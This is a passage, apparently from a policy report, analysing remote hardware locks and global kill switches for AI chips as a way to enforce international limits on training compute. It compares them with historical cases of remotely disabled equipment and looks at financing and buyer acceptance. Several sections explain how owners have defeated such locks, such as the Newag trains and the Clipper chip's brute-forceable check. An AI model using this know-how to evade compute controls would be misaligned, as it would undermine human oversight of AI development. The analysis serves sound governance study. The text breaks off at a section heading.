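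The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while existing AI services kept running. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the draft would require owners to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and to allow continuous checks that it stayed off. As a last resort, an operator could cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point.

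Cutting the power avoids the long wait for locked chips to spread, but inspectors first have to find the buildings that house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had located sites containing only about 15% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, although it searched only for large sites and had traced more than three-quarters of the chips to an owner. Intelligence agencies could presumably find many more sites.

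A government may also refuse to close a known building on its territory. Scher and colleagues would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and then, if necessary, with other means of disrupting the work. They also warn that once someone had trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous to run, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also need more intrusive controls on the use of models.

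### When one laboratory breaks the rules

Suppose governments have agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations. One laboratory secretly begins a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, which will take 250,000 H100-equivalents about 90 days, while everyone else obeys the cap. The other governments find out soon after it starts. The table assumes that each control covers all the world's AI chips and that the laboratory has not broken it.

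| Control | Effect on the laboratory | Effect on everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Global switch | Stops within a week | Stop within a week |
| Weekly licences for individual chips | Stops within a week, if the issuer knows which chips it is using | None |
| Limits on links between chips | Cannot train at a useful speed | Large permitted runs are slower too |
| Approval of training runs | Cannot start, unless it disguises the run | Must apply before each large run |
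| FlexHEG with a cap on operations | Stops on the sixth day, when it reaches the cap | None below the cap |
| Legal order | Stops if its own government acts and it obeys | None |
| Power cut at a monitored building | Stops at once | Others in the same building stop |

The global switch does the most damage here. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, shutting down the laboratory's chips for a week would cost $84 million, while shutting down all 20.2 million H100-equivalents would cost $6.8 billion, about 80 times as much. When the signatures resume, the laboratory can continue from its last checkpoint, so the pause helps only if someone uses the time to make it give up. Owners of the other 99% of the chips would press for this.

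FlexHEG works well in this example because the authorities chose the right rule beforehand. If the run instead stayed below the cap but used a dangerous new training method, the authorities would have to agree on a rule against the method and write it into an update. If each version of the rules lasts three months, a laboratory that installed the old version just before its run began could finish before it had to install the new one. Requiring updates more often would help but leave less time to test each one.

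### When the danger is general

Suppose researchers discover a cheap training technique that could make any leading model dangerous. Several developers may already be using it, but nobody knows which ones.

A global switch suits this case well because the signing bodies only have to withhold their signatures. They do not have to identify a culprit or understand the trick. An authority that issues individual licences could achieve the same result by refusing to renew any of them, but it would have to turn down every request for an exemption, and each government would probably request one for its own army. Device-independent signatures remove the option of granting exemptions, provided that nobody can secretly exempt some chips.

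The other controls are less suitable:

- Link limits would already hold back large training runs, but not small ones that used the trick.
- Governments that approve training runs could reject all new applications, but would also have to withdraw permissions they had already given.
- The authorities behind FlexHEG could not write a rule against the trick until they understood it. They could refuse to extend the current rules, but the chips would keep running until those expired.
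- Legal orders would have to come from every country with a large AI industry. Under the US bill, the department could not act until an incident had occurred, and then only against the company concerned.

Power cuts would require cooperation at many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 used more than 0.1 megawatts. Not all of them contain AI chips, but any government could try to keep a favoured site running undetected.

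In the American cases of June and July 2026, people knew or soon discovered which company's models were involved. If that is typical, governments will need selective controls more often than a global switch. The emergencies that suit a global switch are probably rarer, but could be much worse.

### The arguments for treating all chips alike

Buterin objects to export controls because they rest on trust in one's own side and distrust of the other. He also thinks it is risky for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits, as the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has advocated. If limits are necessary, he would rather apply them to everyone equally. Equal limits could make the lock easier for rivals to accept, since neither would have to fear that the other might shut down only its rival's chips.

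But the laboratory in the example could reasonably bet that nobody would stop 20 million H100-equivalents just to stop 250,000. A single global switch does discourage abuse, because a signing body that used it to harm one country would also harm the countries that support that body.

That protection disappears if one country has secretly broken the lock on its own chips, because a shutdown would no longer affect every country equally. Aarne and Petrie warn that under FlexHEG, a state whose own chips no longer obeyed the rules could refuse to sign the next update and disable everyone else's. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, such a state would need to influence only one signing body.

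Buterin's second argument is that armed forces would find it harder to escape a hardware lock than a legal order. The US bill supports this argument, since its revenue test excludes armed forces from the start. But the lock would stop AI chips in hospitals and weapons laboratories at the same time, and an army is more likely than a hospital to have prepared for that.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a veto could spare hospitals if manufacturers could separate chips for AI research from chips for running finished models. The veto could then apply only to the research chips, while the others would have built-in rules that prevented their use for research. This would keep the hospital running and stop the weapons laboratory's research, but any weapon that ran a finished model on the non-research chips would keep working. The veto also wouldn't stop a dangerous model that already existed.

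A global switch also protects privacy, although Buterin does not explicitly claim this advantage. The chip receives a small file containing a signed week number and reports nothing about its owner or its work. Elsewhere in the essay, Buterin worries about rules that encourage surveillance or lock out large regions of the world. But because the signing bodies collect no data, they cannot tell from the lock who has broken an agreement, and they could not punish only that party if they knew. They would depend on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for evidence.

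As a compromise, a developer could use FlexHEG's receipts to prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design. This needs much more complicated hardware, which every government would have to trust.

Buterin's lock would be easier to inspect than FlexHEG. An inspector would have to confirm that a chip requires the three correct signatures and stops without them. For FlexHEG, an inspector would have to confirm that a programmable processor correctly applies a long set of rules that may change every few months.

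A global switch could later be turned into a finer control. Once every chip has firmware that stops it without a signature, governments could demand a new version that also checks the chip's identity number, which would let them shut off chips individually. Petrie's hardwired circuits would resist such changes. Aarne and Petrie consider rules that would restrict future rules, but conclude that these would be technically hard to build.

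### Combining global and selective controls

A chip could have both a global switch and an individual licence. Buterin's all-or-nothing property requires that no owner can keep running chips during a pause and that nobody can shut down one owner alone at other times. Whether combining the two controls destroys non-discrimination therefore depends on how they work together.

If a chip accepts either the global signatures or an individual licence, the signing bodies can license one army's chips during a pause, which breaks the promise of no exemptions. Requiring both prevents this, because an individual licence is useless without the global signatures, but it also lets an authority shut down one owner's chips by refusing to renew their licences.

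Who can stop a chip depends on how many authorities must refuse to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. Suppose Buterin's three bodies issued individual licences under this rule and also signed the global authorization under the 3-of-3 rule. Any one body could then stop every chip in the world, but stopping only one company's chips would take all three.

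This combination would work well against smugglers, since the bodies would have little reason to protect them. It would not stop the laboratory in the earlier example if one body took its side. That body could also secretly license chips that a friendly government had reported as lost. The FlexHEG report notes that it is harder to prove that no licence has been issued than to prove that one has.

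FlexHEG uses shared rules instead of individual licences, but those rules can still be used to discriminate against one state. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority able to change the rules might slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. That state would bear nearly all the burden, even though every chip had the same rules. Giving each major state a veto would prevent this, but it would also let the state most willing to take risks block stricter rules. Buterin's switch is harder to use against one state in this way because it has no rules about what a chip is doing.

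It may be better to build only the global switch into the chips and leave selective controls to governments. The international bodies would then gain no power to single out a country or company. Each government could still use courts, police and the electricity supply to close a laboratory on its own territory that broke the rules, and inspectors could check that the laboratory had closed.

This would fail if a government protected the laboratory. Other countries could impose sanctions, but if those failed, they could use the hardware only to stop every chip in the world, including their own, until that government gave way.

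## What happened when equipment was disabled remotely

Expired certificates have accidentally stopped millions of devices, but nobody has deliberately stopped a whole class of machines worldwide. Dealers, lenders and manufacturers have disabled particular machines, and suppliers have cut off customers who relied on them. None of these cases involved several international bodies or a worldwide stop, so they cannot show whether such bodies would be willing to disable machines, whether governments would accept it, or how people would cope if everyone's machines stopped together. They are better evidence of how owners get around a lock and what they do afterwards, though the sample is skewed because locks that work without a dispute rarely make the news.

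### Commands to single machines

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership of 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, according to Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. They could not start the combine harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, it was the dealer, Agrotek, that locked them, not John Deere.

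The lock apparently kept the harvesters out of use but did not bring them back. The thieves had reportedly found consultants in Russia to try to bypass it, which they could afford because each harvester was worth $300,000. It is unclear whether the bypass worked, and the account comes from one unnamed contact. The lock also depended on a command reaching each harvester, so thieves who cut the connection first might have been able to use the machines.

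American car lenders disable equipment remotely far more often. A starter-interrupt device lets a lender prevent a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. According to KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* (2014), about two million vehicles had one by 2014, and the device beeps as a payment date approaches. Borrowers agree to it because they need the loan. Atta-Krah writes in the *Iowa Law Review* that subprime lenders, who serve people with poor credit, make the device a condition of lending.

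Some of these devices disable the car when a permission expires rather than when they receive a command, much as the chips would stop running without new signatures. Torque News describes a version in which the borrower receives a new code each month after paying and may need to enter it to keep the car usable.

The device acts only on the car's starter, which is a sensible safety feature. Auto Dealer Today, defending the industry, argues that there is no verified instance of a creditor using one to stop a moving car. A lock on an AI chip, however, would have to stop a machine that was already running.

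Lenders have also wrongly disabled borrowers' cars. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued the loan company USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled vehicles at least 7,500 times and had disabled vehicles at least 1,500 times after explicitly promising not to. These allegations are not court findings, but the problem seems to extend beyond one company. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reports that CFPB supervision also found starter interrupters being used on borrowers who were not behind on their payments. Some states have restricted the devices, according to *Pump the Brakes*, an article in the *California Law Review*.

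A lender loses very little by disabling the wrong car, so it has little reason to be careful. But a mistaken global shutdown of AI chips would also hurt the signing bodies' own supporters.

### Locks that owners did not expect

In Poland, several Impuls trains made by the company Newag would not start after independent workshops had serviced them. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* describes a workshop that already had two immobile trains when a working one arrived. Staff coupled the working train to one of the immobile ones to tow it away, and the working train stopped too. Another Impuls failed in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin.

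One of the workshops, SPS, hired a group of hackers called Dragon Sector. Gizmodo reports that they had a week to revive the trains before the operator would send them back to Newag for more expensive servicing. They compared the software of working and stopped trains and found conditions that made a train lock itself, such as standing still or being at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. They got the trains running again and made their findings public in 2023.

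Newag denies all this. In a statement reproduced by Railway Supply, it said "Our software is clean" and accused SPS of inventing a conspiracy theory to avoid penalties for unfinished work. The two companies sued each other, and Newag blamed the failures on outsiders' interference with the software, according to RAILTARGET. But other operators then reported similar experiences, and Poland's computer emergency response team considered the hackers' findings trustworthy. In a later lawsuit for almost six million złotys, Newag accepted that the hackers had not modified the trains' software. The evidence therefore favours the hackers, though the companies' dispute continued.

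If they are right, the train's lock worked only until someone examined it. A few specialists defeated it in about a week without the manufacturer's help. Secure boot would make an AI chip harder to unlock than a train, but the owner of a disabled cluster could also pay for far more than a week of expert work.

A solar inverter turns direct current from solar panels into the alternating current a house uses. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that it had not controlled the devices remotely and that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had shown the message. Deye said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and these had failed the check because they lacked the safety certification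 required for sale there.

The Rossmann Group wiki, run by consumer advocates, instead accuses Deye of deliberately disabling devices over the internet because the company believed they had bypassed its exclusive US distributor.

Inverters without an internet connection kept working, according to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*. If the inverters had needed regular permission to run, as Buterin's chips would, the disconnected ones should have stopped first. Deye's check may have been automatic, as the company says, but it apparently stopped an inverter only after an unfavourable answer, not when there was no answer. Owners could therefore avoid being shut down by staying offline.

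The American company Sol-Ark, whose own products contain Deye hardware and software, offered discounted replacements until the end of the year to people whose inverters had already stopped working. Governments have since become warier of foreign inverters. The US Federal Communications Commission has added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. According to the industry group SunSpec, an inverter is exempt only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts account for a minimum share of its component cost, currently 65%. It is unclear whether Deye's shutdown influenced the commission's decision.

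### Customers who depend on a supplier

A company that supplies a continuing service can cut off a customer by stopping the service, without needing a lock. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner on 18 July 2025. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data and to products for which it held "fully paid-up licences", as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports.

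Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff for communications and sued Microsoft in Delhi. The court issued a notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the European Union (Lokmat Times, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025). Nayara says the court decided in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the company withdrew its petition. Either way, Microsoft restored the services before a judge had to decide whether an American company could apply European sanctions to an Indian customer.

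Losing email does not seem to have stopped the refinery. Nayara reduced its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts because of the sanctions.

A similar power over AI models caused diplomatic trouble in 2026. In June, US restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. The restrictions lasted only weeks, but the worry continued after they ended. In late July, TechCentral's *After Anthropic ban, US battles 'kill switch' backlash* (2026) reported that American diplomats had been told to counter claims that Washington could switch off AI models overnight. The claims were exaggerated, but a US order had just had that effect on two models.

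The most valuable equipment reported to have a remote off switch is used to make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and cost more than €200 million each. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC relies on them. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that both companies could disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. According to TNW (2024), US officials had expressed concern about the machines, and ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut them down remotely.

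ASML could force a shut-off during the regular servicing and updates that the machines need, according to the anonymous sources in the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML declined to comment, and neither company has used the ability. If the report is right, an invader who blocked ASML's updates might keep a machine running for a while, but would have to maintain it without the only company that makes it.

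### Nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The United States put these locks on its own weapons and kept the codes, so it did not depend on an outsider to unlock them. This is the main reason it could accept the locks, and the main difference between them and Buterin's chips.

Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) traces the decision to put technical controls on American nuclear weapons to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's science adviser reported that hundreds of the weapons stood in allied countries under token guard. At one airfield, an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was the only sign of American control over an armed plane with a foreign pilot. Kennedy ordered the controls for the 7,000 weapons then with NATO commands. The government presented the policy to Congress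 as protection against foreigners, but the adviser worried most about American officers acting on their own.

The military was reluctant to adopt the locks even though Americans kept the codes. The developers first called the device a "Prescribed Action Link", then chose a name that sounded less restrictive. Elliott (2005) writes in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to 00000000 and left them that way until 1977, so that the locks could not delay a launch. Anderson repeats the story but notes that others think the zeros belonged to a different code. About twenty years after development began, half the American warheads in Europe still had simple four-digit locks.

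The reluctance was serious because, as Elliott points out, if one command centre held all the codes, the whole stockpile could become useless if that centre were destroyed or lost communications, but sharing the codes more widely would make a leak more likely. The British government feared that under the American system a submarine commander might be unable to fire after an attack had destroyed the United States. British submarines therefore carry what they need to arm their missiles in safes on board, with a letter from the Prime Minister on when to use them. The Americans developed a backup in which several officers can jointly unlock a weapon. The usual military rule is that any two of n keyholders are enough, with n large enough for at least two to survive.

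An army that used locked AI chips would have the same fear about signing bodies abroad. But it could not be allowed the British solution, because it could then use signatures it held itself to keep its chips running through a pause.

Nuclear planners soon moved away from all-or-nothing control, too. They first proposed a "universal unlock" message that only the president could send. When American doctrine shifted from massive retaliation to measured response, the president needed a way to unlock selected groups of weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany. Governments facing a long pause might want to restart some AI chips before others, and would press for a lock that allowed it.

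Anderson also describes a real 3-of-3 decision from the Cuban missile crisis. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine whose captain thought war had begun. He could fire a nuclear torpedo only if the three senior officers on board agreed, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. His refusal left things as they were, whereas a single refusal with Buterin's chips would stop machines all over the world, so an official with doubts would be under much more pressure to sign.

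Sharing control can also make people careless. In 2007, US airmen mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, although staff should have noticed the error at any of five checks. Each group relied on the others or skipped its part. After years of routine weekly signatures, each of the three bodies might assume that another would notice a danger.

Anderson quotes an assessment that someone with a stolen modern nuclear weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. But these weapons also have armed guards and can destroy their own essential parts if someone tampers with them. AI chips would be harder to protect because there are millions of them, compared with only 7,000 weapons in Kennedy's order, and because the people guarding them during a pause would be the ones who wanted to unlock them.

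### How AI chips would differ

| Equipment | What stops it | Who is affected | Open or hidden | Needs a supplier's continuing service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen harvesters | Command | One dealer's machines | Unexpected by the thieves | No |
| Financed cars | Command or missing monthly code | Individual borrowers | Open | No |
| Newag trains | Conditions in the software, according to the hackers | Trains at rivals' workshops | Hidden | Servicing, but not only by Newag |
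| Deye inverters | Failed authorization check or command | Unapproved devices in the US | Probably unknown to most owners | No |
| Nayara's software | Suspension of service | One company | Open | Yes |
| EUV machines | Shut-off through updates, reportedly | Factories in Taiwan | Known from anonymous sources | Yes |
| US nuclear weapons | Missing code | All weapons or chosen batches | Open | No, the owner maintains them |
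| Buterin's AI chips | Missing weekly signatures | Everyone | Open | Only the signatures |

In every case where someone used the power, most of the world was unaffected, which helped the affected people recover. Nayara could turn to Rediff because Rediff was still running, and Sol-Ark had inverters to sell. If every locked AI chip stopped, customers could turn only to older chips without a lock, which would soon be scarce and expensive.

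Many of the disputes were about who deserved to be stopped, such as whether a borrower was late or an importer had broken the rules. A global switch avoids these questions, but people would argue instead about whether the danger was real, and everyone with a stopped chip would have an interest in the answer.

An openly specified lock also avoids the kind of scandal that followed the discoveries in Newag's trains. But it doesn't rule out a second, secret switch of the kind China suspects is in Nvidia's products. Inspectors who confirmed that a chip checked signatures against the three public keys would still have to look for anything else that could stop it.

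Microsoft and ASML can stop a customer by withholding something the customer really needs. Someone who bypassed ASML's shut-off, for example, would still need parts and expert servicing. But an AI chip can work for years without its maker, so its need for a weekly signature is artificial. An owner who removes the check gets a fully working chip, just as SPS got working trains.

Sanctions like those that led Microsoft to suspend Nayara's service could also create a legal problem for the signing bodies. Microsoft was able to suspend a single customer, but a device-independent signature works for every chip owner, including those under sanctions. A strict reading of sanctions law might therefore forbid a body to issue one. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a single missing signature would stop everyone's chips, so the agreement that set up the lock would have to exempt the weekly signatures from sanctions.

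## Whether buyers and cloud operators would accept such chips

Buterin's lock would give a buyer no direct benefit. The chip would do the same work as one without the lock, but three organisations outside the buyer's control could stop it for a year or two. The buyer's government could offer little protection, because under the 3-of-3 rule a government with influence over one signing body could start a pause but not prevent one.

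### Loans, service guarantees and insurance

In March 2026 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips and borrows against them, announced an $8.5 billion loan secured on computing hardware and a customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values the Meta contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more. The loan is non-recourse, so if the borrower defaults, the lenders can generally claim only the pledged assets. If missing signatures stopped the chips, they would produce no revenue and the customer might be excused from paying, so the lenders could lose both kinds of security at once.

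A second loan followed in May, for up to $3.1 billion over about five and a half years. It pays for equipment for two customers with credit ratings below investment grade, according to CoreWeave (2026). CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) defines the borrower's "available cash" as the money it receives from customers under their service agreements, plus payments from certain financial hedges. If the chips were paused for a long time, most of that cash could stop coming in while interest was still due. The interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark, and that margin alone comes to about $140 million a year on the full amount. If the borrower defaulted in the second year and the lenders demanded repayment, it would also owe a premium of 2%, or up to $62 million.

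In August, CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6 billion for about five years, although the customer contracts backing the loan last only three years on average. CoreWeave (2026) presents the gap as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand. The lenders are therefore relying on CoreWeave to find new customers for the chips in the loan's final two years, and a two-year pause could take up that whole period.

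If lenders put the chance of a pause at 1% a year and expected to lose half their money in one, they would need about half a percentage point of extra interest to cover the risk. That is affordable, since strong demand from investors lowered the interest rate on the May loan by the same amount while the banks were arranging it. With a 10% chance, lenders would need five points, which would more than double the margin the borrower pays over the benchmark rate. Real lenders would probably ask for more in both cases, because a pause would hit all their chip-backed loans at once. Clear and narrow conditions for a pause would therefore make locked chips cheaper to finance.

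Cloud operators would also need to rewrite their service guarantees. They commonly promise that a service will be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. A seven-day stop would cut that month's availability to 77%. Operators would want their contracts to treat a missing signature as force majeure, an event beyond their control that excuses them from their obligations. Customers would then bear the loss and would probably demand the right to stop paying, which would pass some of the loss back to the operators and their lenders.

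Insurance works badly for a loss that hits everyone at once, because premiums from a thousand data centres can pay for a fire at one of them but not for a pause at all of them. At a rent of $2 an hour each, a one-year pause would cost the owners of 20.2 million H100-equivalents about $354 billion. Insurers would probably exclude deliberate pauses, as property policies often exclude seizure by a government, but might cover short accidental ones up to a limit. CoreWeave's May agreement includes a schedule of insurance requirements, so lenders with similar terms might have to accept a gap in cover before financing locked chips.

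### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia set out its position in August 2025 in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Three months before the post, Reuters had reported that Bill Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a licence under export controls.

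Reber argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers so that one flaw can't shut down a system. He calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and expects them to damage trust in American technology. As a historical example, he cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to read them. He accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional software under the user's control. He compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

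Some of Reber's objections apply only to secret or selective switches. He objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but buyers would know about Buterin's lock before they paid. He also compares such controls to a car dealer who can stop one driver, but the signing bodies could only stop all the chips at once. He lists medical scanners, casino machines and game consoles as products that contain Nvidia chips. Buterin exempts consumer hardware, and a sensible definition of "industrial-scale" would exempt most of the others too.

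A single point of failure is a problem for an open lock too, and Buterin's version has three, one for each signing body. Backups would make an accident less likely, but the lock could not include the kind of extra layer Reber wants, because that layer would keep the chips running when a signature was missing.

A hacker who stole a signing key could not use it to turn chips off, because signatures only keep them running. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to stop one of the bodies from signing until the current licences expired. Three organisations are easier to guard than millions of chips, but each would be a far more valuable target than any one chip, especially for a country at war with an enemy that relied more on AI.

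The Clipper chip, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to read them, is a precedent for owners defeating a chip's controls more than for hackers exploiting them. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* recounts that a 1994 paper found a weakness in the check that protected the government's access. The check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values, so a user could try values until one passed, then use the encryption without giving the government access. Nobody could guess a modern digital signature this way, but the owner of a stopped AI chip would have the same motive to look for a flaw. The Clipper chip's commercial record is also discouraging, since few manufacturers chose to use it and the government dropped it in 1996.

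No lock of this kind could work if users controlled the software, as Reber prefers, because owners would turn the lock off as soon as a pause began. Nvidia itself has moved partly away from user control by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### What suspicion did to sales of the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025).

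Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's announcement, which cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and statements by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The regulator published no evidence of a shutdown switch in the H20, and Nvidia denied that one existed. Debate in Washington about future chips had therefore contributed to suspicion of a chip already on sale.

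Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. Officials also asked Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their orders, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. One worry was that paperwork Nvidia's buyers had to submit to the US government could reveal client data. In September, the regulator told companies to cancel tests and orders of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

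Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in late July, but that was before the summons. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia estimated it could ship $2–5 billion worth the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Actual H20 sales that quarter were $50 million, according to TrendForce, 1–2.5% of the estimate.

Suspicion was only one cause. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical tension and growing competition. The US government wanted 15% of the sales proceeds but had not yet published a rule. American officials had also made the H20 less attractive in China by calling it a "fourth-generation" chip that would help to hold back Huawei, a Chinese rival. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers supplied 41% of the country's AI server chips in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to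 55% from about 95% in 2022. US export controls must explain much of that fall.

Still, the episode shows that a government with domestic suppliers can turn buyers away from a foreign chip without proving that the chip has a switch. But China approved some imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

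International control of the keys would partly answer China's objection to American control, but it might not persuade government buyers in any country. According to Business Reporter, Nvidia responded to the August notices by saying that neither the Chinese nor the American government would depend on the other country's chips for its own work. A government that wants "sovereign" computing, meaning AI systems that no foreign power can switch off, would have the same reason to refuse a chip that needed foreign signatures.

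### Restrictions that buyers already accept

Many buyers accept chips that report on themselves or need a licence. Cloud customers value attestation because it helps protect their data, and companies pay for Nvidia's virtual GPU software even though it slows down without a licence. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But in these cases the owner or customer gets something in return. A supplier that sells licences also loses money if it wrongly cuts off a paying customer, whereas the signing bodies would have no such commercial reason to keep the chips running.

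New US rules require an export licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional hub in Malaysia, appears willing to accept compulsory location checks. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, said that if promising to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool helped customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He objected more to the extra paperwork for honest customers, and worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

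Foreign cloud companies seem less willing to accept limits on whom they serve. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told them to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and quotes the complaint that this "will definitely hurt business".

Rudometkin's answer suggests that buyers would accept considerable control if the alternative were no chips at all. But this incentive wouldn't necessarily apply to Buterin's lock. The United States restricts exports to keep chips from particular users, and a device-independent signature neither reveals where a chip is nor lets anyone stop one chip without stopping the others. The lock alone would therefore give Washington little reason to approve a sale to a buyer it distrusts. It might approve the sale if the buyer's country joined a wider agreement with inspections, or if the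 chip also had a location check.

### What would make the lock easier to accept

Requiring the lock only on new chips would favor countries that already own many older ones. A country that bought heavily before the lock became standard could keep its older chips running through a pause, while a latecomer with only new chips would lose all its AI computing. Latecomers would have good reason to insist that existing chips be retrofitted, or that everyone retire them by a set date.

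Publishing the lock's design as an open standard would help reduce the suspicion that hurt Nvidia's H20. Huawei could then build the lock into Chinese chips with the same three public keys, so Chinese buyers would not have to trust Nvidia. Other governments would have to trust Huawei's version, though, so each side would want to inspect the other's factories.

Buyers would also prefer a chip that sends nothing out. China's Ministry of State Security warned in July 2025 that foreign chips might collect data and send it to their makers. With a signed week number, the chip would not have to send anything. The hash tree suits existing chips better, but it would require the chip to send data out, so it may be harder to sell.

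Compensation for accidental shutdowns would be fairly cheap. At $2 an hour, a week's rent for one H100-equivalent is $336. If the yearly chance of a week-long shutdown is 14.5%, an annual fee of about $49 per H100-equivalent, or 0.3% of a year's rent, would cover the expected loss. Governments would still need to back the compensation fund, since a single accident could cost it $6.8 billion before it had collected that much.

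Full compensation for a deliberate pause is much harder. Owners would have less reason to break their locks, but governments facing a bill of $354 billion a year might press the bodies not to order one. Paying only the owners' interest would be a cheaper compromise. If each H100-equivalent carried $30,000 of debt at 9%, the interest would be $2,700 a year, less than a sixth of the lost rent. Lenders would also have to postpone repayment of the principal, but many owners could then survive a pause without defaulting.

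None of these measures would matter much if buyers could get an equally good chip without the lock. Suppose rental prices rose tenfold during a one-year pause. An unlocked H100 would earn about $175,000 that year, while a locked one would earn nothing. With a 1% chance of such a pause in each of three years, the unlocked chip would be worth about $5,000 more, or roughly a sixth of the 2025 price of an H100. A more effective lock would make computing power scarcer during a pause, so buyers would pay more for a chip without it. Manufacturers that adopted the lock voluntarily would therefore have to offer a large discount or lose sales to those that did not.

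## How the hardware could be made compulsory

Buyers would pay more for a chip without the lock, so governments would have to require the lock. They could do this through a handful of companies, because nobody can yet make advanced AI chips without them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. TSMC also has no rival of comparable scale in the advanced packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of the chips.

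### Who could check for the lock

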